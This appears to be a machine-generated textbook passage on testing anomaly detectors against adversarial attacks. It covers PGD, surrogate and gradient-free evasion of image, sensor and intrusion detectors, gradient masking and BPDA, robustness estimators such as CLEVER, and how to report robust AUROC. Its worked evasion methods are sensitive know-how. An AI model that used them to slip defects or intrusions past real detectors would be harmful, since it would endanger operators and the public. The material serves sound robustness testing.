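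Suppose a detector takes two numbers and reconstructs both as their average. It reconstructs the anomaly (1.0, 0.2) as (0.6, 0.6), so the score is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The gradient of the score is (0.8, −0.8). With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the attacker lowers the first number and raises the second to get (0.9, 0.3). The reconstruction stays the same, and the score falls to 0.18. Raising both numbers by 0.1 would have left the score at 0.32.

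The same attack works on any score with a usable gradient. Cao and colleagues ran it against five image detectors on the toothbrush category of MVTec AD, with an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

| Detector | Basis of the score | Clean AUROC | Robust AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR-GAN | Reconstruction | 96.7 | 0 |
| SPADE | Nearest neighbours | 88.9 | 0 |
| CFlow | Normalizing flow | 85.3 | 0 |
| FastFlow | Normalizing flow | 94.7 | 0 |
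| CFA | Distance from normal features | 100 | 0 |

After the attack, every defective toothbrush scored lower than every intact one. The attacker could alter both kinds of image, though, and toothbrushes are just one of the benchmark's 15 categories.

### A learned stand-in for nearest-neighbour distances

The gradient of a nearest-neighbour score jumps too much to guide PGD well, so Khan and Krawczyk instead followed the gradient of DistanceProbe, a small surrogate network that predicts the distances.

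Their target uses a 22-million-parameter version of DINOv2, a vision network that learned from unlabelled images, with its weights frozen. The detector resizes and crops each image, divides it into 1,024 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and computes 384 features for each patch. Its memory bank holds the patches from one to eight normal images, or "shots". As in the PatchCore variant described earlier, the image's score is the mean of the largest 1% of patch distances (about ten of the 1,024).

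The attack works as follows:

1. Run 50 normal images, none of them in the memory bank, through DINOv2 and compute each patch's true distance $d$ to the nearest stored patch.
2. Train DistanceProbe, which has three layers, to predict $\log(1+d)$ from a patch's features. The logarithm keeps a few very large distances from dominating the training.
3. Compare the predictions with the true distances on a batch kept out of training. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the patches in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated, was above 0.85 in every category.
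4. Run 20 steps of PGD from a random starting point within an L-infinity budget of 8/255, following the gradient from DistanceProbe back through DINOv2 to the pixels.
5. Score the altered image with the original detector, using its true distances.

The rank correlation is only a preliminary check. DistanceProbe was trained on normal patches, so its predictions may be poor for defective patches and for the unusual features that PGD produces. The original detector's scores show whether the attack worked.

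The table gives the results at four shots. PRO measures how well the detector locates defects, weighting small and large defects equally. MPDD is a smaller benchmark of metal parts.

| Dataset | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | PRO, clean | PRO, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 97.5 | 25.8 | 92.4 | 11.3 |
| VisA | 91.2 | 24.9 | 92.5 | 20.7 |
| MPDD | 78.7 | 32.1 | 90.5 | 5.9 |

All three attacked AUROCs are well below 50%, so the detector usually ranked defective images as more normal than intact ones. Storing more normal images didn't help much. Going from one shot to eight on MVTec AD raised the clean AUROC from 96.5% to 98.0%, but the attacked AUROC only went from 20.8% to 23.5%.

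SuperAD, like the attacked detector, combines DINOv2 with a memory bank. SuperAD lost about 10% of its pixel score when the lighting changed, while the attack cut the other detector's PRO on MVTec AD by 88%. The comparison is rough because the detectors, datasets and measures differ, but it suggests that this design can cope well with new lighting and still fail badly under attack.

Khan and Krawczyk's attacker also had help. PGD maximized

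$$\hat L = \text{mean}_{\text{normal patches}}\ \hat a_j \;-\; \text{mean}_{\text{defective patches}}\ \hat a_j$$

where $\hat a_j$ is the predicted score of patch $j$. Computing this requires knowing which patches are defective, and the attacker got that information from the defect masks that come with the datasets. Someone who damaged a part on purpose would know roughly where the damage is, so the assumption is not absurd, but it belongs in the threat model.

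This objective suits an attacker who wants the detector to mark the wrong places. It is less suited to a saboteur who wants a defective part to pass, because it also raises the scores of the normal patches in the defective image. Suppose the image's score is the mean of its ten highest patch scores, and 20 patches are defective and score 0.6 while the rest score 0.1. The image then scores 0.6. If the attack lowers the defective patches to 0.2 but raises the normal ones to 0.4, the image still scores 0.4. If the attack had left the normal patches alone, the image would have scored 0.2.

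The attack also raises the scores of intact images, but a saboteur may be unable to alter those images. The AUROC of 25.8% could therefore overstate or understate the danger from a saboteur. A tester could measure that danger by attacking only the defective images and minimizing their scores directly.

It is also unclear how often a nearest-neighbour detector needs a stand-in. Cao and colleagues' PGD attack used SPADE's own score and reduced its AUROC to 0 with a quarter of the budget, though only on toothbrushes. A tester can try both methods on each image and keep whichever result harms the detector more.

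### Searching without a gradient

PGD can't attack an isolation forest or other tree model because it has no gradient to follow, but a tester can search by trial and error. If the tester can see the anomaly score, the simplest search changes one feature at a time, keeps any change that lowers the score, and stops when the detector no longer flags the input or the queries run out.

Suppose an isolation forest of 100 trees, each built from 256 points, needs an average of 5 splits to isolate an anomaly. The anomaly's score is $2^{-5/10.2} = 0.71$ by the formula given earlier. If the threshold is 0.6, the attacker has to raise the average to just over 7.5 splits. A change that adds three splits in each of 30 trees raises the average to 5.9 and lowers the score to 0.67. An attacker who sees scores will keep that change and add more to it.

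An attacker who sees only alarms can start from the other end, with a normal input that already passes, and move it towards the anomaly. In the four-sensor example, the attacker starts at (0, 0, 0, 0) and repeatedly tries the point halfway between the closest reading that passes and the nearest one that doesn't:

| Query | Readings | Length | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 2.24 | no |
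| 2 | (3, 1.5, 0, 0) | 3.35 | yes |
| 3 | (2.5, 1.25, 0, 0) | 2.80 | no |
| 4 | (2.75, 1.38, 0, 0) | 3.07 | yes |
| 5 | (2.63, 1.31, 0, 0) | 2.93 | no |

After five queries, the attacker has readings that pass and are 1.54 away from the anomaly, close to the minimum of 1.47. The search gets this close because the straight line from the origin happens to be the best route. In general it isn't, so methods such as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump then move along the edge of the alarm region to look for a closer point.

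Tariq and colleagues warn that black-box attacks often need hundreds of queries per input, and sometimes millions. For a tester who holds a saved copy, queries use only computing time. The saved trees also contain every cut-off, and the score is constant between neighbouring cut-offs, so the tester needs to try only one value in each gap. A tree built from 256 points has at most 255 cut-offs, so a forest of 100 such trees has at most 25,500. The tester can therefore check every change to a single feature, but when several features change at once, there are soon too many combinations to check.

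### Attacking a surrogate

An attacker who can't query the detector can train a surrogate model, attack that, and hope the altered inputs also evade the real detector. Alatawi's test of fifteen intrusion detectors, described earlier, worked this way. The tester runs the same attack but can also run the altered inputs through the real detector to see how many evade it.

Tariq and colleagues compared surrogate attacks with full-knowledge attacks on the same detectors. They used standardized sensor data and an L-infinity budget of 0.1, which is a tenth of a standard deviation. Each surrogate was a simpler network than the detector it imitated. The table gives F1-scores under 40-step PGD.

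| Detector | Data | No attack | Surrogate | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCRED | Synthetic | 0.890 | 0.655 | 0.492 |
| MTAD-GAT | Mars rover | 0.950 | 0.727 | 0.687 |
| MTAD-GAT | Soil-moisture satellite | 0.894 | 0.815 | 0.775 |
| MTAD-GAT | Servers | 0.999 | 0.749 | 0.665 |

The surrogate attacks lowered the F1-score between 59% and 85% as much as the full-knowledge attacks did. Keeping a detector's weights secret would therefore have offered limited protection against an attacker who could obtain suitable training data.

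It is less clear whether the attack caused false alarms or missed anomalies. It maximizes the network's own error, which should raise anomaly scores and cause false alarms, and Tariq and colleagues do report that MSCRED flagged every input. But a detector that flags every input catches every anomaly, so its recall should be 100%, and they report 50%. That recall and the reported precision of 48.5% are what an average over the two classes would give if the detector had flagged nothing and 3% of the data were anomalous. For MTAD-GAT on the Mars rover data, they attribute the drop in performance to false alarms in one passage and to missed anomalies in another. Running separate attacks to cause false alarms and to hide anomalies, and counting the two types of error separately, would have shown which errors each attack caused.

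The third detector, CLMPPCA, monitored a satellite for the Korean Aerospace Research Institute. It flags readings that differ too much from its predictions. In the first of the satellite's ten subsystems, PGD raised the average prediction error from 0.025 to 0.688 when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and to 0.333 when the attacker used a surrogate. The full-knowledge attack kept the error above the threshold throughout, so CLMPPCA flagged everything as anomalous. CLMPPCA's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was then offline while they looked for a defence.

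Attacks made with a surrogate can also evade detectors built in a completely different way. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) trained four tree models and two neural networks as detectors on labelled data. They used one dataset of electric vehicle charging sessions and another of sensor readings from a small replica of a factory clean room. The attacker had the data but knew nothing about the detectors' design, and trained a small neural network as the surrogate. The attack could change only continuous features, within their valid ranges.

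The table gives the share of anomalies that each detector caught under PGD, with the L-infinity budget in the column heading.

| Detector | Charging, no attack | Charging, 0.11 | Charging, 0.31 | Clean room, no attack | Clean room, 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 0.921 | 0.836 | 0.685 | 0.978 | 0.851 |
| LGBM (trees) | 0.892 | 0.813 | 0.656 | 0.963 | 0.851 |
| Random forest (trees) | 0.910 | 0.833 | 0.682 | 0.955 | 0.843 |
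| XGBoost (trees) | 0.908 | 0.834 | 0.688 | 0.970 | 0.813 |
| MLP (neural network) | 0.927 | 0.890 | 0.790 | 0.582 | 0.560 |
| DNN (neural network) | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.600 | 0.478 | 0.485 |

The attacker computed every change on a neural network, but the tree models' detection rates fell the most. On the charging data at a budget of 0.31, they fell by 22 to 24 points, compared with 14 for the MLP and 12.5 for the DNN. Tree models are harder to attack directly because they have no gradient, but this did not protect them from an attack computed on a neural network.

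The DNN missed more than half of the anomalies in the clean-room data before the attack began, so its steady results there are not a sign of robustness. Meskini and colleagues note that researchers usually regard changes above 0.3 as too visible to be stealthy, but that rule comes from images and is a poor guide to what an operator would notice in a charging record. They report results for four attacks but not for random noise of the same size, so some of the damage at a budget of 0.31 may have come from the size of the changes alone.

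The choice of attack also made a large difference. At the same budget of 0.31 on the charging data, CatBoost caught 68.5% of the anomalies altered by PGD but 87.7% of those altered by DIM, which randomly transforms the input while computing the attack. DIM was developed for images, and Meskini and colleagues suggest that its transformations work less well on charging data, whose features can take only restricted values.

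Meskini and colleagues report both detection rates and attack success rates, but the detection rates are safer to use. They define the success rate as the share of anomalies that the detector misses. With no attack, CatBoost caught 92.1% of the anomalies in the charging data, so the success rate should be 7.9%, but they report 1.22%.

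## Checking that the attack was strong enough

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, because the tester can show the altered anomaly that passed as normal. A failed attack proves much less, because the detector may be robust or the tester may have searched badly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, but a defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

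Researchers have often mistaken a poor attack for a robust model. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven relied on making attacks fail. They broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits the designers had set for the attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke 13 newer defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Almost all had been tested with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence, but many of these tests reused an attack that had worked on an earlier defence.

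### Gradient masking

PGD needs a gradient that points towards a lower anomaly score. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient is zero, wrong or too noisy to follow, even though a damaging perturbation exists within the budget.

The toy detector computes $A(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and flags scores above 1. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, PGD lowered the score of the anomaly at (1.0, 0.5) from 1.25 to 0.97. Suppose the detector rounds each feature to the nearest 0.05 before computing the score. A tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. A tester would conclude that the detector withstands the attack, but the input (0.90, 0.40) still scores 0.97 and passes.

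Athalye and colleagues handle such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attack computes the score with the rounding in place but the gradient as if there were no rounding. In the example, PGD's first step of 0.04 reaches (0.96, 0.46), which the detector rounds to (0.95, 0.45) and still flags. The second reaches (0.92, 0.42), which the detector rounds to (0.90, 0.40) and passes. Without rounding, (0.92, 0.42) scored 1.02 and raised the alarm, so rounding made this anomaly easier to hide.

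Randomness inside a model can also mask the gradient, as can a long chain of computations that makes the gradient vanish or explode. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work showing that standard code computes incorrect gradients through diffusion-based purifiers. A test of AdvRAD, or of another detector built on a diffusion model, could have the same error.

Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary classifiers trained on voting data. The classifiers were often so confident that the limited precision of computer arithmetic rounded their gradients to zero. A different loss function solved the problem.

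### Comparing the attack with other attacks

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of masking, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expand them into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. The table gives the main checks, adapted to anomaly detectors.

| Check | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many small steps with one large step | Many steps do more damage | The search is stuck or its steps are too large |
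| Double the steps and add random starting points | Little further damage | The search stopped too early |
| Compare PGD on the detector with surrogate attacks and gradient-free searches | PGD does more damage | The detector masks its gradient |
| Try random noise within the same budget | Noise finds nothing that PGD missed | PGD is failing badly |
| Keep raising the budget | Damage keeps growing until the attack always succeeds | The attack has a fault |

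A single check can be misleading. On the detector that rounds its inputs, PGD does as badly with 40 steps as with 20, so a tester who only doubled the steps would wrongly conclude that the attack was strong enough. A few hundred tries with random noise will almost certainly reveal the problem, because about one in 64 random points within the budget passes as normal. Noise is much less likely to succeed on an image with 150,000 colour values. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least 10,000 random tries per input, but even then, finding nothing is weak evidence.

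For common image datasets and a perturbation budget of 8/255, they say that gradient attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though one case needed a million. They also recommend trying at least ten random starting points. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so computing time is a poor reason to stop early.

Testers should compare attacks on each input as well as on average. Suppose PGD hides 60 of 100 anomalies and a gradient-free search hides 40, including 15 that PGD failed to hide. An attacker who tries both methods hides 75, and PGD's failures on those 15 may be due to gradient masking.

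*Keep It Real* (2025) made such comparisons for two purifiers based on image compression. The Hyperprior purifier performed well against attacks that used its true gradient, but the classifier's accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and BPDA. With the other purifier, CRDR, attacks that used the true gradient were the most effective or close to it, which suggests that its robustness was mostly real. At a budget of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so CRDR may also mask its gradient to some extent.

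Raising the budget helps test the attack because the correct result is known once the budget is large enough. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same grey. Intact and defective images then get the same score, so a robust AUROC above 50% means the attack is failing. If the attacker alters only anomalies, a large enough budget lets them replace each one with a normal input that passes, so the attack success rate must reach 100%.

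This reasoning assumes that size is the only limit on the attacker. In the four-sensor example, an attacker who could change only sensor 2 could not evade the detector at any budget. A tester who imposes other limits like this should remove them for this check, then restore them for the measurement.

### When the attack pursues the wrong goal

An attack can pass all these checks and still be weak because it optimises the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss function consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect search may return an input that does not cause the model to make an error.

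The objective that Khan and Krawczyk used against their nearest-neighbour detector also rewards raising the scores of normal patches, so it is the wrong objective if the goal is to get a defective part through inspection. Running the attack for more steps would not help, because it would only optimise the same objective further.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that some useless defences probably satisfy all of it. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. They also find that the best attacks were usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences, and often little more than gradient descent with a better loss.

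### Planting an input that the attack should find

Another way to check an attack is to run it on a model that is known to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) developed such a test for classifiers in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. It works like a unit test in software, which runs a piece of code on a case with a known answer:

1. Take a test image and generate many randomly altered versions well inside the perturbation budget, plus at least one at its edge.
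2. Run them through a copy of the classifier and record the features just before its final layer.
3. Train a new final layer to put the original and the inner versions in one class and the edge versions in another. If it separates them perfectly, every edge version is an adversarial example for the original image.
4. Run the attack on this modified copy and record whether it finds any input in the second class.
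5. Try a similar number of random perturbations, to see how easy the task is.

The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. It should also do much better than the random perturbations, since otherwise the test was too easy. The test changes only a copy, so the deployed model stays frozen.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the attacks used in 13 published evaluations could find adversarial examples planted where an adequate attack should find them. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences with better attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. One of these two had a reported accuracy of 60.15% under attack, but the attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left batch normalization in training mode, so the classifier was changing during the attack. Fixing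 this and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the share of planted examples found to 100% and lowered the classifier's accuracy under attack to 1% or less.

The other newly broken defence combined a classifier with a detector for adversarial perturbations. For such systems, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. The inverted version plants examples that the detector rejects and reverses the detector's decisions, so an attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two versions. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced the system's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

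A pass doesn't guarantee a sound evaluation, since two of the 13 evaluations passed despite their flaws. In one, the attack worked properly but was given the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the modified copy always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, random perturbations succeeded more than 75% of the time, which made the test too easy.

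Zimmermann and colleagues designed the test mainly for classifiers with a linear final layer and say that a nearest-neighbour model would need a modified version. For a nearest-neighbour anomaly detector, a tester could add random noise to an anomaly, as large as the budget allows, and store the noisy version's features in a copy of the memory bank. The noisy version then scores 0. The unaltered anomaly will probably score low too, because its features are similar, so the tester would set the threshold for this copy between the two scores. If the attack can't find an input that the modified detector accepts as normal, its failure against the real detector is weak evidence of robustness.

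### PatchShift and FeaturePurifier

Khan and Krawczyk's protection for their nearest-neighbour detector, which consists of two defences, shows how these checks apply to a published result.

DINOv2 divides an image into a fixed grid of 14-by-14-pixel patches. A perturbation computed for one position of the grid should do less harm if the grid moves, so with PatchShift, the detector scores eight versions of each image: the original and seven copies with a random number of rows cut from the top and columns cut from the left, up to seven of each. It takes the median of the eight distances at each location and smooths the result.

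FeaturePurifier is a small network placed between DINOv2 and the nearest-neighbour search. It learns to turn the features of an altered image back into those of the original while leaving unaltered features alone. To train it, Khan and Krawczyk make four noisy copies of each stored normal image and one copy attacked with ten steps of PGD.

PatchShift's random shifts can mask the gradient, because a perturbation that works for one shift may not work for another. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation, or EOT, which averages the gradient over several random draws. If $t_i$ is the $i$-th random shift, the attack follows

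$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x A(t_i(x))$$

Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the score by 4 units under half of the shifts and raises it by 1 unit under the others. An attack that uses one random shift gets the direction wrong half the time. The average effect is a fall of 1.5 units, so an attack that averages over enough shifts will brighten the pixel.

Khan and Krawczyk's adaptive attack averages over ten random shifts at every step, includes FeaturePurifier in the gradient, and uses BPDA for the shifting operation. The table compares it with 20-step PGD and one-step FGSM. All attacks have a budget of 8/255, and the figures are percentages for the protected detector with four stored images.

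| Dataset | Measure | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | AUROC | 97.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 67.1 |
| MVTec AD | PRO | 91.9 | 72.5 | 64.4 | 64.9 |
| VisA | AUROC | 89.5 | 73.3 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| VisA | PRO | 91.3 | 81.7 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| MPDD | AUROC | 76.3 | 61.6 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| MPDD | PRO | 84.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 52.1 |

On MVTec AD, the adaptive attack lowered AUROC to 67.1%, compared with 76.2% under plain PGD, so evaluating with PGD alone would have overstated the detector's robustness by nine points. On VisA, the adaptive attack was weaker than PGD by 0.7 points of AUROC, which could be chance, since PGD's result had a standard deviation of 1.0 across three random seeds. The seven-point difference in PRO is less likely to be chance, because the standard deviation there was only 1.2.

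An attacker who knows about the defences can still use plain PGD, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as much damage. On VisA, the adaptive attack clearly missed some effective perturbations. Ten shifts per step may be too few to give a steady gradient. Khan and Krawczyk could check this by averaging over 50 or 100 shifts.

They write that FGSM was the weakest attack in every setting and treat this as evidence against gradient masking. However, in their results on MPDD, FGSM lowered PRO more than PGD did, to 57.3% compared with 59.2%. The standard deviation is 6.4 points, so the difference may well be chance, but it doesn't support the claim.

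Khan and Krawczyk also varied the budget on MVTec AD and VisA and took the smooth decline in AUROC as a sign of genuine robustness. Their largest budget was 16/255, at which AUROC on MVTec AD was still 67.0%. The growing-budget check is unfinished because they never tried a budget at which the attack had to succeed. At 128/255, for example, an attacker could bring AUROC down to 50% or lower, since it could make every image the same grey.

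This series used plain PGD instead of the adaptive attack, so the curve overstates robustness. On MVTec AD, the adaptive attack did about as much damage at 8/255 as PGD did at 16/255.

Their results under an L2 budget are also weak evidence of robustness. AUROC on MVTec AD fell only to 93.6%, but the budget was 64/255, or about 0.25. Changing every colour value in a 448-by-448 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 24, nearly 100 times as large.

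Khan and Krawczyk conclude that the adaptive attack rules out gradient masking, but this claim is too strong because they report no test with more steps, random noise or a gradient-free attack. They explain that AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers, does not fit a detector without a classification head. However, a simple gradient-free search needs only the anomaly score. *A Few Large Shifts*, a 2025 paper on detecting adversarial images, includes a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking.

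FeaturePurifier also trained on the same kind of attack that the evaluation used, which Carlini and colleagues warn against.

The defences probably help, since AUROC on MVTec AD was 67.1% under the adaptive attack, far above the unprotected detector's 25.8% under PGD. But 67.1% is an upper limit on the detector's robustness against this kind of attacker, because a better attack could lower it. A useful next test would fix the eight shifts, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for random defences. If the attack did no better against fixed shifts, something other than randomness would be limiting it.

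### CLEVER: estimating robustness from slopes

Some methods avoid the problem of weak attacks by not attacking the model. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced one called CLEVER in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates a size of perturbation below which a classifier's decision can't change. Testers have also applied it to anomaly detectors for a simulated chemical plant.

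For an anomaly detector, the reasoning starts from the amount by which an anomaly's score exceeds the threshold. If the score can fall by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the input, any perturbation smaller than

$$\frac{A(x) - \tau}{L}$$

leaves the score above the threshold. $L$ is the steepest slope within a chosen distance $R$ of the input, so the result is valid only up to $R$. For an L2 budget, the slope is the L2 norm of the gradient. For an L-infinity budget, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

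In the toy example without rounding, the anomaly at (1.0, 0.5) scores 1.25, which is 0.25 above the threshold. The steepest slope within an L2 distance of 0.2 is about 2.64, so no perturbation shorter than 0.25/2.64 ≈ 0.095 can hide the anomaly. The shortest perturbation that hides it has a length of 0.118, so the lower bound is correct but conservative.

Finding a neural network's steepest slope exactly is usually too hard. CLEVER measures the slope at batches of random points near the input and keeps the largest value from each batch. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maximum values, to estimate the steepest slope in the region. If it underestimates that slope, it overestimates the robustness, so a CLEVER score is not a certificate of robustness.

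Goodfellow (2018) shows in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that CLEVER can fail in the same way as a gradient attack. If a model rounds its inputs, CLEVER almost always measures a slope of zero and gives an extremely high robustness estimate without any warning. For the toy detector that rounds to the nearest 0.05, it would return the maximum of 0.2, although a perturbation of length about 0.11 hides the anomaly.

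Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that BPDA solves the problem. They tested an image classifier with two kinds of preprocessing that mask the gradient: JPEG compression and reducing the number of colour levels. With BPDA, the average score for randomly chosen target classes was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.278 with JPEG compression and 0.262 with fewer colour levels, so neither step made the classifier look more robust.

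The reply is convincing for a masking step that the tester knows about and can replace. It is a weaker answer to Goodfellow's broader concern that numerical errors can hide the slope without anyone noticing. CLEVER is also useless for an isolation forest, whose anomaly score is flat between cut-offs. Every measured slope would be zero, so CLEVER would give the forest the highest possible robustness score however easy it was to evade.

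### Structural Gradient Alignment

A newer method, Structural Gradient Alignment (SGA), compares the pattern of a model's gradient with the image. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) presented it in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*. They suggest that robust models tend to be most sensitive along visible structure, such as the outlines of objects. In less robust models, the sensitive pixels are more scattered.

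SGA computes one gradient for each image and converts the image and the gradient into edge maps. It then measures how well the two maps match. One measure is the Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared edge pixels divided by the total number in both maps. If each map has 100 edge pixels and they share 60, the similarity is 120/200, or 0.6. The model's SGA score is the average over all the images. These can be public photographs unrelated to the model's task.

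Wang and colleagues tested 38 image classifiers and vision-language models, which take both pictures and text. They divided the models into four groups and compared SGA's ranking within each group with the ranking from a 50-step PGD attack. Using ten public photographs, SGA ordered 83.72% of model pairs the same way as PGD, while guessing would give 50%. CLEVER averaged about 72%. SGA agreed with PGD on 96% to 97% of pairs in its best group but only 70% to 76% among large vision-language models that answer questions about pictures.

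SGA ranked 14 classifiers in about 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test one of them on 1,000 images. But SGA only ranks comparable models against each other and doesn't estimate how many anomalies an attacker could hide, so it is of little use to a company with a single detector.

Wang and colleagues did not test any anomaly detectors, and there is reason to doubt that their results would carry over. An inspection detector should be sensitive to a small scratch on a smooth surface, not mainly to the outline of the part. SGA was also less accurate for vision transformers than for the older ResNet design, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer. SGA also needs a gradient, so it cannot be used on isolation forests.

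Wang and colleagues recommend using SGA before attacks or formal proof. A team with dozens of candidate detectors might use it to decide which to attack first, but the team would still need to attack some of them to find out whether the ranking holds for anomaly detection.

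## Choosing the figures to report

After running a strong enough attack, the tester has two scores for each input, one from before the attack and one from after it. The tester can summarise these scores in several ways, and correct summaries of the same test can lead to different conclusions about whether the detector is robust.

### Eight scores under attack

Suppose four normal inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four anomalies score 6, 7, 8 and 9. The alarm sounds above 5, so the detector catches every anomaly and raises no false alarms. The attacker can move any score by up to 3. (A real budget limits the change to the input, not to the score, but the arithmetic is the same.)

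If the attacker can alter only the anomalies, their scores fall to 3, 4, 5 and 6. Only the last is above 5, so the detection rate falls from 100% to 25%. To find the AUROC, the tester compares each anomaly with all four normal inputs and counts a tie as half a correct pair:

| Anomaly's score after the attack | Normal inputs below it | Ties | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
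| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The total is 14 of 16 pairs, or 87.5%. This is fairly high even though the detector now misses three out of four anomalies, because most of the anomalies still rank above most of the normal inputs but have dropped below the threshold.

If the attacker can alter both kinds of input, the normal scores also rise, to 4, 5, 6 and 7. Counting each tie as half, the four anomalies then score higher than 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 of the normal inputs, and the AUROC falls to 4.5/16, or 28%. Half the normal inputs cause false alarms, but the detection rate is still 25%.

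An attacker who raises only the scores of normal inputs also leaves the AUROC at 87.5%, but the detector now catches every anomaly and falsely flags half the normal inputs. The same robust AUROC can therefore describe a detector that misses most anomalies or one that raises many false alarms.

### Robust AUROC

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the scores of the normal inputs and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ those of the anomalies, all after the attack. Robust AUROC is

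$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\mathbf{1}[b_j > a_i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[b_j = a_i]\right)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. It needs no threshold, so it helps a buyer compare candidate detectors before deciding how many false alarms to accept.

The figure should come with the attack, the budget and the kind of input attacked. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) computes AUROC with no attack and with attacks on only the normal inputs, only the outliers, and both. Attacking both effectively doubles the budget. In the example, moving both kinds of score by 3 toward each other brings them 6 closer together.

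*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) defines worst-case AUC more narrowly, as the lowest value an attacker can cause by altering each outlier within the budget. An actual attack gives only an upper limit on this value, as the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) points out, and a lower limit requires a proof.

Attacked AUROCs can be far below 50%. Mirzaei and colleagues report 2.5% for PatchCore on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An operator couldn't fix this by reversing every decision, although that would produce an excellent detector if the AUROC were this low without an attack. Reversal would ruin the results on unaltered inputs, and an attacker who knew about it could push the scores the other way.

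AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, including those that flag half of all normal inputs. An attack can therefore do serious damage at the threshold in use while barely lowering the AUROC. FPR95 is the share of outliers that pass as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a strong PGD attack that doubled the FPR95 but lowered AUROC by only 6.72%.

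The name FPR95 can be confusing because the metric treats normal inputs as the positive class. A "false positive" is therefore a missed anomaly, whereas in most security work it is a false alarm. According to *Out-of-Distribution Data*, researchers often report this false-positive rate as the attack success rate. It helps to check which error a paper reports before comparing figures.

### Detection rate at the deployed threshold

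An operator mostly wants to know how many attacked anomalies the detector will still flag. The detection rate at the deployed threshold shows this directly, provided it is reported with the false-alarm rate.

In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020), the best existing detector for CIFAR-10, when set to accept 95% of normal inputs, missed 4.17% of outliers without an attack and 99.02% under one. The attack altered both normal inputs and outliers, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve by altering only the outliers.

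The threshold has to stay where it was before the attack. In the eight-score example, lowering it to 4 after the attack would catch the attacked anomalies at 5 and 6 without false alarms. Reporting a detection rate of 50% on that basis would be wrong, because the deployed threshold is 5 and catches only 25%.

Resetting the threshold on attacked normal inputs is also a mistake, because the result describes a different detector from the one deployed. After the attack, these inputs score 4, 5, 6 and 7, so avoiding false alarms would require a threshold of 7, which misses every anomaly and gives a detection rate of 0%.

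### Setting the threshold on separate data

To set a threshold, the tester takes a calibration set $C$ of normal inputs and chooses a false-alarm budget $\alpha$. The threshold is then

$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\{A(x) : x \in C\}\right)$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the score that a share $1-\alpha$ of the calibration inputs do not exceed. With 200 inputs and a 5% budget, about ten inputs score above the threshold. With a 1% budget only about two do, so a couple of unusual inputs can determine where it lies.

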